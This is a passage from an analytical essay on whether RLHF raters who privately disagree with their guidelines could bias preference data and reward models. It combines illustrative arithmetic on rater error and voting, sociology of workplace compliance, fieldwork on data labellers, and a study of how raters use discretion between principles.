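The argument requires dissenting raters to share a lean that differs from everyone else's. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that a rater may favour an answer that supports the user's mistaken belief because it feels kinder, even if the rater does not share the belief. Lambert notes that developers often don't think to cover such tastes in the criteria they give raters. Raters who fully accept the guidelines could have these tastes too. If Maria and Tom both favour warm openings 70% of the time where the rules give no guidance, the data leans towards warmth, but Tom's disagreement with the rules explains none of that lean. To support the argument, a study would have to find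 that raters who reject the rules use their discretion differently from those who accept them.

If Tom's taste is closer to users' taste than the developer's is, his lean in open cases might also make the data a better measure of what users want, even though it moves the ratings away from what the developer meant.

### Random and reversed ratings

Some simple arithmetic shows why the direction of raters' errors matters so much. The shares and rates in the following examples are illustrative, not measurements of any real workforce. Suppose raters who apply the rules carefully would choose answer A over answer B 80% of the time. Call this rate P. If a share r of the ratings comes from people who click at random, as Priya does, half of those ratings go to A by luck. The rate at which the data favours A becomes:

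(1 − r)P + r/2

With r = 0.1, this is (0.9 × 0.80) + 0.05 = 0.77.

RLHF researchers have allowed for this kind of error from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked contractors to compare one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. When fitting the reward model, they assumed a 10% chance that the contractor had answered at random. They reasoned that people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better, which the usual logistic formula does not allow for.

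If the model doesn't allow for random ratings, they shrink the differences between scores, and they shrink the largest ones most. When raters prefer A to B at a rate of 0.80, the logistic formula gives a score difference of 1.39, which falls to 1.21 if 10% of the ratings are random. At a rate of 0.95, the difference falls from 2.94 to 2.25. Random error averages out in the sense that collecting more ratings makes the developer more certain that A beats B, but more ratings do not restore the lost difference.

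Other raters may choose the worse answer on purpose, as at least one contractor has done. If raters reverse a share s of the ratings, the rate becomes:

(1 − s)P + s(1 − P)

With P = 0.80 and s = 0.1, this is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The formula also equals (1 − 2s)P + s, which is the formula for random ratings with r = 2s, so one reversed rating lowers the result as much as two random ones. If raters reverse fewer than half of the ratings, A is still preferred more often.

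*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) uses the same formula to study Direct Preference Optimization. It introduces a correction for reversed labels and proves an upper limit on the error of a model trained with it, assuming the developer knows the reversal rate, s. Reversals multiply this limit by 1/(1 − 2s), which is 1.25 when s is 0.1 and 5 when s is 0.4. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so the developer would need about 1.6 times as many ratings to make up for 10% reversals, and 25 times as many for 40%.

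Experiments also suggest that random labels weaken the signal gradually. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), researchers trained reward models on data with different shares of random labels and tested them on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 0.5. The models scored 0.804 with 25% random labels, 0.757 with 50%, 0.722 with 75% and 0.532 with 100%. Performance stayed stable when they added a systematic calibration error to the labels, so a consistent error does not always mislead the reward model, though it is more likely to if it favours answers with a particular feature.

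Both formulas assume that raters' errors don't depend on the answers' content, which is often unrealistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models reversals whose probability depends on the content and on how the two answers compare. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that complex or ambiguous prompts typically produce more disagreement, and flags about 39% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset as noisy. This percentage is hard to interpret as an error rate because Anthropic's raters mostly used their own judgment, and there were no official answers to compare their labels with.

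Extra confusion on hard prompts weakens the signal most on those prompts, but it doesn't favour either answer. Errors in only one direction can change which answer wins. Suppose careful raters would choose a plain answer over a warm one 60% of the time. If raters reverse 30% of their choices in both directions, the plain answer still wins 54% of the time. But if they reverse 30% of the choices that would have gone to the plain answer and none of the others, the plain answer wins only 42% of the time (0.7 × 60%), and the warm answer becomes the preferred one.

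### A shared lean

Raters can also create a preference where the developer has none. Suppose one cover letter opens with "I'm sorry to hear about your job" and the other goes straight to the draft. The rule about personal experience doesn't cover this case, and the developer considers the letters equally good, so the target is 0.50. Now suppose that 30% of the ratings come from people who, like Tom, think the rules make the chatbot too cold, and that they choose the warm opening 70% of the time. The other raters split evenly. The rate for the warm opening is:

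(0.7 × 0.50) + (0.3 × 0.70) = 0.56

For any target rate P, the rate in the data is (1 − f)P + fq, where f is the share of ratings from people who lean and q is the rate at which they choose the feature. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* uses an equivalent formula for its hypothesis that stressful work shifts raters' preferences, and its figures are also illustrative.

A reward model that fits this rate exactly will score the warm opening about 0.24 higher than the plain one, since ln(0.56/0.44) ≈ 0.24. Collecting more ratings will not remove this difference. With 100 independent ratings of such pairs, the standard error is about 0.05, so the developer could easily mistake a rate of 0.56 for an even split. With 10,000 ratings, it is about 0.005, and the same rate looks like a firmly established preference for warmth.

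A lean of this size can also reverse close decisions. If the raters who don't lean chose the warm opening 45% of the time, the overall rate would be (0.7 × 0.45) + (0.3 × 0.70) = 0.525, and the warm opening would win. If they chose it only 20% of the time, the overall rate would be 0.35, and the plain opening would still win. The lean is therefore most likely to change the result where the developer's own preference is weak.

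This can happen without raters influencing one another, because Tom and others like him can favour the same feature while working alone. Correlation between raters causes a different problem, because each additional rating provides less new information. *Rater State Bias* gives the example of 1,000 raters in equal groups of 200, with one rating from each rater. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the effective number of independent ratings is only 1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 48. The correlation makes the average lean harder to measure but does not change its size. According to the paper, nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

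The calculation may overstate the lean's importance because it covers only the cases that the rules leave open. If those are one in five of the pairs that differ in warmth, and raters follow the rules in the rest, the average rate across all such pairs moves by only 0.012. How much this matters depends partly on whether the reward model learns to favour warmth in general or only in the kinds of conversation where the rules leave the choice open.

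An average rate above 0.50 also doesn't guarantee a higher average score. Shapira and colleagues compare the scores that a reward model trained on unlimited data gives to answers that endorse a user's false belief and to answers that correct it. They prove that, if the model can fit the raters' choices exactly, endorsing answers score higher on average if and only if the log-odds of raters choosing them, averaged over pairs, are positive. Log-odds give extreme rates more weight, so a few pairs in which nearly all raters reject the endorsing answer can outweigh a mild preference for it in the rest. Suppose raters choose the endorsing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs but only 10% of the time in a tenth, where the false belief is dangerous. The average rate is 0.505, slightly in favour of endorsement, but the average log-odds are about −0.04, slightly against it.

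### What a majority vote does

A common remedy for unreliable ratings is to have three people judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If each person independently chooses an answer with probability p, the majority chooses it with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Applied to the examples above, this gives:

| Ratings | Target rate | Rate in the data | Score difference | Rate after a vote of three |
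|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 10% random | 0.80 | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0.87 |
| 10% reversed | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.83 |
| 30% with a shared lean | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.59 |

Voting moves every rate further from 0.50, whatever caused the difference. When 10% of ratings are random, the vote picks the better answer 87% of the time instead of 77%, which makes up for the random ratings if the developer only wants to know which answer is better. But voting also increases the shared lean from 0.56 to 0.59, and the score difference from 0.24 to about 0.36. Larger panels increase the lean further. A panel of 101 such raters would choose the warm opening about 89% of the time, although neither the developer nor most of the raters have a preference.

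These results assume that the developer draws each panel at random from the whole workforce. If all three raters come from one team with a shared reading of the rules, they will agree more often, and voting will change the rates less. Voting has no effect when each pair has only one rater, as most of InstructGPT's did.

If the developer wants to know what share of people prefer an answer, voting distorts the result even when no rater makes a mistake, because it turns 80% support into 90%. Keeping all three ratings would avoid this and would not enlarge the lean towards warm openings, but the rate would still be 0.56.

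## Whether raters accept the rules they apply

The first premise is that some raters do not endorse the rules they apply. A single contractor who thinks one rule is silly would make this true but would barely change a dataset. If people like Tom supplied 3% of the ratings in the earlier example instead of 30%, the score advantage of warm openings would shrink from 0.24 to about 0.02.

A rater may also fail to endorse a rule because she doesn't care about it. She fits the premise that raters apply rules they don't endorse, but she doesn't support the rest of the argument, because she has no contrary opinion to fall back on when the rules leave a case open. Sociologists have theories about when workers adopt their employer's views, stop caring or disagree in private. Most of these theories come from workplaces very unlike a rating project, so the few direct observations of raters deserve more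 weight.

### Force, pay and shared values

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni sorted organisations by how they get people to join and stay. The textbook chapter *Formal Organizations* summarises his scheme, in which coercive organisations such as prisons use force, utilitarian ones such as businesses offer pay, and normative ones such as churches and charities rely on shared values. Etzioni expected prisoners to resent the prison, employees to follow the rules for as long as the pay is worth the trouble, and volunteers to feel morally committed to the cause. An organisation can mix these types, as when a hospital pays its nurses but also appeals to their sense of duty.

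A contractor who rates answers for the money and is free to leave belongs mainly in the utilitarian group. By Etzioni's reasoning, she would treat the rule about personal experience much as a courier treats the rule about where to leave parcels. She would want to know what it requires, and might never wonder whether it improves the chatbot. The scheme therefore predicts that many raters will be indifferent to the rule, and that fewer will agree with it, like Maria, or disagree with it, like Tom. This prediction covers only the typical case, and it is less convincing where people can't afford to quit.

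### Control through belief

Some employers want their staff to do more than calculate. *Engineering Culture* (Kunda, 2006) describes one of them, a large American technology company that Kunda calls Tech. The book was first published in 1992 and grew out of his 1987 doctoral thesis at MIT. For this ethnography of the company's engineering division, Kunda observed everyday dealings and company rituals, interviewed people at length, and collected the texts in which managers set out the company's culture.

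Tech had grown from a couple of hundred people to tens of thousands across several sites. Its managers credited its success to hard work, sacrifice and belief in the company, and wanted newcomers to share this outlook. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on Kunda's book, lists choreographed messages from leaders, trained culture experts and internal publications among their methods. The managers presented Tech as an informal place that valued initiative and self-determination, but they rewarded and punished people in ways that encouraged the kind of initiative that got the most work out of them. Kunda calls this normative control. Managers try to shape what employees think and feel so that employees will choose for themselves what the company wants.

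In a short 1995 account of the project, also titled *Engineering Culture*, Kunda recalls that academics disagreed about companies like Tech. Some repeated the managers' claim that a strong culture made employees both fulfilled and productive, while others saw a tyrannical attempt to get into people's minds. Kunda's engineers fitted neither account neatly. According to the summary of his findings in *Beyond Dis-identification* (Costas and Fleming, 2009), they sometimes embraced the role Tech prescribed and sometimes distanced themselves from it through cynicism and scepticism. They could play the role in front of their superiors while privately resenting it. The sociologist W. Richard Scott, commenting on Kunda's book, adds that the pressure still affected employees who knew that managers were manipulating them.

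In her 1983 study of Delta Airlines flight attendants, Arlie Hochschild distinguished two ways of meeting such demands. In surface acting, an attendant changes only her outward manner, smiling at a rude passenger while still angry. In deep acting, she works on the feeling itself, perhaps by imagining that the passenger is afraid of flying, until she can smile sincerely. According to Costas and Fleming, attendants who had done this for many months found it hard to tell their own selves from the company's, even off duty.

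Surface acting should be easier for a rater like Tom than for a flight attendant, because he has no passenger to convince and the software doesn't record how he feels about his choice. If he instead tries to see each pair of answers as the developer would, he is doing something closer to deep acting, which may be one way people come to hold the views they are paid to apply.

### How cynicism can keep people compliant

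In *Working at a Cynical Distance*, Fleming and Spicer (2003) argue that privately mocking the rules can help keep people following them. They contrast three views of cynical employees. Management writers tend to treat cynicism as a psychological defect that managers should correct. Humanist critics treat it as a defence that keeps the company out of employees' inner lives. On the third view, which Fleming and Spicer develop, cynics privately reject the company's values but still perform its rituals. Their cynicism makes them feel independent, while their conduct maintains the system they look down on.

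Fleming later found an example at a communications firm. Costas and Fleming describe how managers there ran team-building exercises that cast employees as schoolchildren. The employees thought the exercises childish but took part anyway, and their contempt helped them see themselves as rational adults. Costas and Fleming suggest that feeling they have protected their real selves may help employees fit into the routine of work more easily.

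If raters are like this, Tom may tell his friends every evening that the developer has absurd ideas about warmth, feel better for it, and rate as accurately as Maria the next morning. A workforce could then contain a lot of dissent that never reached the data. In *Beyond Power and Resistance*, Fleming and Spicer recount how scholars who once looked for strikes began to count cynicism and foot-dragging as resistance too. This difference matters for a dataset because foot-dragging may change a rater's ratings, while cynicism alone does not.

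Cynicism doesn't protect everyone. Costas and Fleming focus mainly on people to whom even their private self has come to feel foreign, such as a London management consultant they call Paul. A rater in this condition might doubt whether her opinion of the two cover letters was really her own.

### Engineers with careers and contractors with tasks

These theories were based on people with steady jobs, colleagues and often a career to think about. Tech's engineers encountered its ideology in meetings, publications and speeches, while a contractor may know the developer only through guidelines on a screen. A contractor writing in SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool*, who rated AI answers for several outside firms, never knew whose product the work was helping to shape, which would make it difficult to adopt that company's values. Even high-tech employers with strong cultures did not extend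 them to everyone. The economist Michael Piore, in another comment on Kunda's book, points to the workers whom such companies deny the autonomy that engineers enjoy.

If contractors get little normative control, they probably feel less pressure to adopt the developer's view. They also have less to resent. The cynics in these studies were reacting to employers who wanted enthusiasm, whereas a contractor can follow a rule without pretending to admire it. If we rely on the sociology of corporate culture, we may therefore overestimate both private rebellion and sincere conversion among raters. Etzioni's calculating employee seems a better starting point for understanding raters.

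Rating projects differ in this respect, however. InstructGPT's raters could question the researchers directly, so they saw far more of the developer's thinking than a contractor hired through intermediaries does. OpenAI's screening may also have selected people who already endorsed its standards. Rating guidelines often use moral language too, and a rater who spends months deciding which answers are harmless may find it harder to stay neutral than a courier delivering parcels does.

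Contractors who strongly dislike the rules can also leave, and some presumably do. The raters who stay would then agree with the rules more, on average, than everyone the vendor first hired, even if nobody changed their mind.

### Fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how raters regard their instructions. In June and July 2019, they did several weeks of fieldwork at two firms that label images for other companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. Both are "impact sourcing" firms, which recruit from poor and vulnerable groups. The researchers watched people work and sometimes took part. They held 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger labelling companies in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images in its product. They developed their themes from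 the notes, documents and transcripts as they went along, rather than testing a hypothesis.

The Buenos Aires firm employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from slums and other very poor neighbourhoods. They had steady jobs with benefits but earned $1.70 an hour, the legal minimum, which left them well below the poverty line. The Sofia firm had three salaried employees and a pool of about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East. It paid them by the picture and sometimes by the label. Most of those interviewed were satisfied with the pay, though many wanted more regular work. The Sofia freelancers resemble chatbot contractors more closely than the Argentine employees do.

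In the first of three projects that Miceli and colleagues describe, the Sofia freelancers marked damage in photographs of cars. They chose the damaged part from a list, drew a polygon around the damage, and classified its type and severity. The client, a Spanish company, had sent a PDF with step-by-step instructions and examples. Eva, the founder of the Sofia firm, thought the pictures were for an app that would process insurance claims. (All the names are code names.) Ali, who briefed the five freelancers and checked their work, did not know what the pictures were for and had not asked.

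When the freelancers' labels diverged, Ali called them into the office to go through the pictures together. Eva said that problems came from people misunderstanding the requirements or interpreting the pictures differently, and seldom from laziness. She saw the remedy as "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Her firm exercised a narrow kind of normative control, since it tried to change how people saw the pictures. It wanted them to agree on where a scratch ended, but apparently did not mind what they thought of the client.

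The team in Buenos Aires had a rarer kind of job, in which the raters had to invent the categories themselves. A large local company was trying out several labelling firms before choosing one, and asked each to count and classify the vehicles entering a petrol station on video. The raters began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then wondered whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several of them worried that they did not know exactly what the client expected. "We try to guess what the client would value the most," said Nati, a quality analyst. This resembles deep acting, except that the raters were imagining the client's wishes instead of trying to produce a feeling in themselves.

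The third project, again in Sofia, had the most contestable categories. Three people labelled the faces in selfies and family photographs by sex, age group and ethnicity for a facial recognition model. The ethnicity options were Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". There was no Middle Eastern category, although about 98% of the firm's workers came from the Middle East. The age groups overlapped, so a two-year-old could count as a baby or as a boy. But Ali recalled that nobody had asked him anything about the project, and he seemed surprised that the researchers found it interesting. When the interviewer admitted having trouble telling whether someone was over 65, Ali pointed to the emailed instructions, zoomed in on the skin around a person's eyes, and said that everything was clear.

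### What the raters accepted

When Miceli and colleagues asked what quality meant, people at both firms and at the larger companies said, in various ways, that it meant doing what the client expects. Raters rarely settled doubts among themselves. They took them to a reviewer, who could pass them on to a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. Raters mostly did not feel that anyone was imposing labels on them. They often called the labels "self-evident" and the work "very straightforward", and in most cases the client's labels seemed to match what they saw in the pictures.

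This is the best evidence here against assuming that quiet raters secretly disagree. Miceli and colleagues interpret it using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of symbolic power, the authority to impose categories so successfully that people take them as natural. On this interpretation, the raters agreed with the labels because they had stopped noticing that someone had chosen them. The fieldwork doesn't establish that the job had this effect, since a new recruit would also call a car door a door. But for the first premise, it doesn't matter whether raters learned to see the pictures that way at work or in childhood. If they find the client's labels obvious, they have no conflicting opinion to bring into the data.

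The raters also accepted the client's right to decide. Miceli and colleagues report that even where a classification conflicted with someone's own values, the view persisted that "the one who is paying" could impose it. People who think this way can follow rules they don't endorse for as long as the client keeps paying. The clearest example in the study is Eva, a manager, who told the researchers that her firm usually obeyed everything clients said because their interpretation usually made sense. She later called the face project one of the most controversial in the firm's portfolio and stressed that it was important to raise moral questions about such work, though she doubted that clients would spend time or money on them. Anna, an intern assessing the firm's social impact, thought that clients would prefer a company "that doesn't ask too many questions".

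Raters' statements about right and wrong labels are harder to interpret. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, was once entirely sure of her interpretation until the client told the team that it was all wrong. She concluded that she had "been wrong all along". She may have looked at the pictures again and changed her mind. But if good work means doing what the client expects, a label that the client rejects is wrong by definition, and she could have said the same thing without seeing the pictures any differently. She may have been applying the client's standard without adopting it, as a meat-eater does when he tells his vegetarian friend what not to eat.

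The interviews may also overstate how fully raters agreed with the rules. Only ten interviewees are listed as annotators, and eight of them worked in Sofia. The firm had proposed the Sofia interviewees, and most of them spoke limited English. The researchers say that some oversimplified their answers and often couldn't go into depth. Someone speaking a third language to a foreign visitor, in a conversation arranged by their employer, might say "It's easy" whatever they thought of the rules. The researchers' coding scheme includes struggles over the meaning of things, with moments of subversion by raters, so at least some people did not accept everything.

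Chatbot raters also have more to disagree with than most image labellers do. Two people looking at the same dented car will probably agree on which door is damaged, but they may well differ over whether the reply "I know how it feels to lose a job" is kind or presumptuous. Many raters have presumably used chatbots and formed opinions about how they should talk. The face project is a reason for some caution, since people can find even contestable categories obvious. We can't tell from the fieldwork how often chatbot raters find their guidelines obvious.

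### Why silence is weak evidence of agreement

Denton, Díaz and colleagues later extended the fieldwork's conclusions to crowdworkers, who find tasks through online platforms and may never deal with a manager. In *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), they write that workers tend to regard the people who commission tasks as better informed and to judge from their standpoint. They cite Miceli and colleagues for the first point, so it rests on the Buenos Aires and Sofia findings, not on new observations.

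Crowdworkers who disagree with their instructions have little reason to say so. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on their working conditions. In one survey, 94% had done work that a client rejected or did not pay for, and clients often reject work because their own instructions were unclear. Clients can block workers who give them feedback, and Amazon has reportedly suspended Mechanical Turk workers' accounts for criticising the company. A worker who has lost pay for misunderstanding an instruction is unlikely to tell the client that she thinks it is wrong.

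The freelancers in Sofia were better placed to speak up. They could ask Ali questions on a messaging channel or in the office, and as far as the fieldwork shows, he did not penalise them for asking. Their silence about the face project is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that the labels didn't trouble them. But the channel was for questions about how to follow the instructions, so someone who understood the ethnicity labels and thought them absurd would have had nothing to ask.

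### Objections from chatbot raters

Contractors on chatbot projects have sometimes objected outright to a rule. In December 2024, Google changed its instructions to the GlobalLogic contractors who evaluated answers from its Gemini chatbot. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relies on internal guidance obtained by TechCrunch, reports that Google had previously told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Google now told them not to skip prompts that needed specialised knowledge, but to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

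One contractor responded that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". This rater apparently wanted accurate ratings, as they believed Google did, and thought the new rule was a poor way to get them. Tom's complaint about the cover letters is different, because he prefers an answer that the rule forbids. The contractor's objection would not give them a reason to favour any particular kind of answer, but it might make them less willing to spend time on a medical question they felt unqualified to judge.

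Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style, format and other things besides content. A spokesperson said that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, since it asked people to rate only what they understood. This defence is reasonable if whoever uses the ratings also keeps the notes and treats a judgment about formatting as only a judgment about formatting. If only the overall rating is kept, a non-specialist's preference for the tidier of two medical answers will look like a doctor's preference for the more accurate one, whether or not the non-specialist agreed with the rule. Google also said that the ratings do not directly affect its algorithms and that it uses them in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. On that account, the episode shows that a rater disagreed with a guideline, but not that the disagreement entered training data.

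SlashGear reports more general complaints from AI raters whom the Guardian interviewed. They worried about unchecked biases and about judging medical answers without medical qualifications. They also described vague instructions, little training and deadlines too short for careful work. The SlashGear author remembers the same time pressure. Many of the raters now warn friends and family about AI, and some have banned their children from using it.

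But a rater can distrust the product and still agree with the rules. Someone might keep her children away from chatbots because she thinks the guidelines are right and has seen how often the answers break them. The complaints about vague instructions suggest that raters want more guidance. Several of the people Miceli and colleagues interviewed also found their work easier when the client gave clear instructions and fewer categories. Apart from the worry about bias, the raters' complaints are about the conditions under which they apply the rules. These complaints could lead raters to work less carefully, but they do not imply that raters share a preference for one kind of answer.

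Press reports also can't show how common dissent is, because journalists mostly hear from people with complaints. The skipping story quotes one of GlobalLogic's thousands of raters. An anonymous survey of whether raters agree with their instructions would be more informative. The InstructGPT raters told OpenAI that their instructions were clear, but they could still have thought some were wrong.

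To measure endorsement, a survey would have to ask about particular rules and pairs of answers, as Jikeli and colleagues' disagreement box did for tweets. It would need a "no opinion" option so that it does not count indifferent raters as supporters or critics. The vendor should not see individual answers, because it decides who gets more work. The survey should also include people who have left the project, since some may have left because of the rules, and the developer may still be training on their ratings.

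## Where the rules leave room, and whose views fill it

Even if a survey found thousands of raters like Tom, their opinions could change the ratings only where the guidelines leave them a choice. Suppose the second cover letter now opens with "Losing a job can feel like losing part of yourself." The line sounds as if it came from someone who has lost a job, though the chatbot doesn't claim to have lost one. The rule about personal experience doesn't settle whether this is acceptable, so Maria and Tom each have to decide, and either can choose or reject the letter without breaking the rule.

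The second premise depends on cases like this, or on work that nobody observes. The third is that raters who reject the rules lean the same way when they use their own judgment. There is good evidence that raters often have to use their own judgment, but much less evidence that disagreeing with the rules makes them lean the same way.

### Officials who make policy one case at a time

Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) is the classic account of how much freedom rules leave to the people who apply them. Lipsky, a political scientist, argues that staff in schools, police forces, welfare departments and lower courts have wide discretion over who receives benefits and penalties. A legislature may write the welfare law, but a caseworker decides whether an excuse for a missed appointment is good enough. Over thousands of appointments, such decisions become the policy that the public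 encounters.

Lipsky saw a contradiction in these jobs, because officials are supposed to respond to each person's circumstances but have to process people in bulk. He contrasts them with a drill sergeant, who can get recruits to march in step without knowing their state of mind. Chatbot raters have a milder version of this problem, since the guidelines ask them to work out what each user wants, but the task has a time limit.

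The political theorist Zacka (2018) argues that many front-line officials who can't meet every demand of their role narrow their idea of it, often without noticing. A rater might likewise come to see her job as spotting emojis and stock phrases. If many raters narrowed the job in the same way, the data would give more weight to whatever they still checked, even if none of them objected to a rule.

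The comparison with officials is limited because a developer can have a second person redo any rating, while a police officer's decision on the street is hard to repeat. Researchers also dispute how much freedom officials still have. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Social Work and the (Exaggerated) Death of Discretion*, Evans and Harris consider Lipsky's analysis still relevant to the argument over whether social workers have lost their discretion. *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service* objects that Lipsky left out senior managers, whose own discretion can add to the confusion and contradictions that front-line staff face. In rating projects, the developer has this discretion. When OpenAI reversed its priorities between InstructGPT's training and evaluation, it changed the data far more than a single rater's reading of an unclear rule could have.

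### Why a clear principle can leave a case open

Better drafting would settle some cases, but probably never all of them. In *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, Razeghi (2026) draws on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, to argue that even a clearly worded principle can leave open which facts of a case matter, how broadly the principle applies, and how much weight it has against other principles. Two people can therefore hold the same principle and reach different but reasonable judgments. Maria may think the line about losing part of yourself deceives the user as much as an outright claim of experience would. Another rater who likes the rule just as much may think the line is only a general remark about people.

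The developer could add a sentence that allows general remarks, but it would then have to decide whether "We all know how that feels" counts as one. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) describes an item as ambiguous if it is a corner case for the particular guidelines being used. The developer therefore can't find every gap by rereading the guidelines. It has to see the answers, and each new version of a chatbot may produce kinds of answer that nobody anticipated when writing the rules. The paper also cites research in which annotators' interpretations of the same guidelines changed as they worked.

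Raters can interpret a rule differently even when none of them dislikes it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an experiment in which a panel of language models judged answers by fixed rules. The models had no pay dispute with the developer and no careers to protect, but their default readings of the rules still differed. A principle favoring the most helpful response also frequently conflicted with the safety rules. The researchers then told the models to use one of 12 interpretive strategies, much as courts use established canons to read statutes, and tested whether this made the judgments more uniform.

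### Consensus, conflict and indifference

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure how often a list of principles leaves the choice to the rater. They used two public datasets of people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers, taking 2,354 pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 dataset and 16,422 from PKU-SafeRLHF, which a group at Peking University built. Neither dataset came with a full list of the principles behind it, so they borrowed 21 one-sentence principles from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project on writing rules for a chatbot with input from the public. These principles include being as helpful as possible, not saying racist or sexist things, not acting as if giving official professional advice, and protecting free speech.

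For every pair, the researchers asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o which answer fitted each principle better, taking one principle at a time and allowing it to choose neither. They also swapped the order of the answers, and excluded the few verdicts that depended on the order. They then sorted the pairs into three groups:

- In a consensus, at least one principle supports one answer and no principle supports the other.
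- In a conflict, at least one principle supports each answer.
- In indifference, no principle supports either answer over the other.

In one of the conflicts, a user wanted to convince a friend to adopt atheism. The first answer mentioned how belief in God might benefit the friend. The second only asked how the user wanted to persuade the friend. GPT-4o rated the first answer better at balancing both sides and avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and more obedient. The human rater preferred the first.

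The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or favored neither response. Raters had to choose between principles when they conflicted, and had even more freedom when no principle favored either response. Buyl and colleagues point out that rewriting the list tends to exchange one problem for the other. Adding principles will leave fewer pairs where none applies but probably create more conflicts, while narrowing them may reduce conflicts but leave more pairs where none applies.

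These percentages don't measure how much room a real project leaves for judgment, because the 21 principles are unranked, while guidelines often specify which consideration takes priority. InstructGPT's evaluation instructions would have resolved some of these conflicts, though raters still had to decide when one answer was much more helpful than another.

### Which principles won

To see how raters used their discretion, Buyl and colleagues calculated how often they went against a consensus, which the researchers call arbitrariness:

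arbitrariness = consensus pairs in which the rater chose the unsupported answer / all consensus pairs in which the rater had a preference

Someone who chose at random would score 50%. Anthropic's raters scored 28.9%, and PKU's scored 14.4% for their overall preferences. PKU's separate judgments of which answer was more helpful and which was safer scored 20.0% and 14.0%.

The researchers used a different measure for conflicts, which they call supremacy. The supremacy of one principle over another is the share of their conflicts in which raters chose the answer that the first principle supports. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" support different answers in 100 pairs, and raters choose the less harmful answer in 75, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.75. To rank all the principles, the researchers gave each one a weight, using the same logistic formula that links a reward model's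 scores to raters' choices. They used the set of weights that best fits all the conflicts together, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games.

In Anthropic's data, the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty ranked highest, though no principle prevailed in every conflict. Helpfulness, obedience and free speech ranked near the bottom. Raters may hold these priorities themselves, but this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm, so raters who cared mostly about free speech could have produced the same order by doing the task as asked.

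### Departures from principles the raters never saw

Nobody gave these raters the 21 principles. Anthropic had largely left its raters to interpret "harmful" for themselves, and the PKU dataset used its own 19 categories of harm. A rater who went against a consensus therefore did not disobey any instruction, and may have had a good reason that none of the principles covered. Razeghi's description of such cases as misreading or ignoring the text of the principles does not fit these raters.

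The consensus can also be weak. If GPT-4o finds that one answer sounds slightly less like professional advice and sees no other difference, that one principle out of 21 is enough for a consensus. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether an answer fits even one principle, such as "reject cruelty", can take discretion, and here GPT-4o exercises it. In Bai and colleagues' small check, Anthropic's researchers disagreed with the raters on about 37% of items, so disagreement with GPT-4o on 28.9% of the consensus pairs isn't surprising.

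The study is good evidence that a list of general principles leaves people with choices to make. It can't show how often raters break guidelines they have actually received, or whether those who do so disagree with the guidelines. To learn this, researchers would need the real guidelines and raters' opinions of them.

### What reward models and chatbots kept of the ordering

Buyl and colleagues also compared the raters with reward models and chatbots. They measured how much two rankings of principles differed by the share of pairs the rankings put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

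| Judge | Against consensus, Anthropic | Against consensus, PKU | Ranking difference from raters, Anthropic | Ranking difference from raters, PKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters, overall preference | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Raters, helpfulness only | – | 20.0% | – | 25.6% |
| Raters, safety only | – | 14.0% | – | 32.1% |
| Llama-3 reward model | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 13.1% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
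| Most-downloaded reward model | 21.0% | 18.3% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 chatbot before RLHF | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 chatbot after RLHF | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Mistral chatbot before RLHF | 8.0% | 58.7% | 39.1% | 42.3% |
| Mistral chatbot after RLHF | 9.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% | 48.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
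| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |

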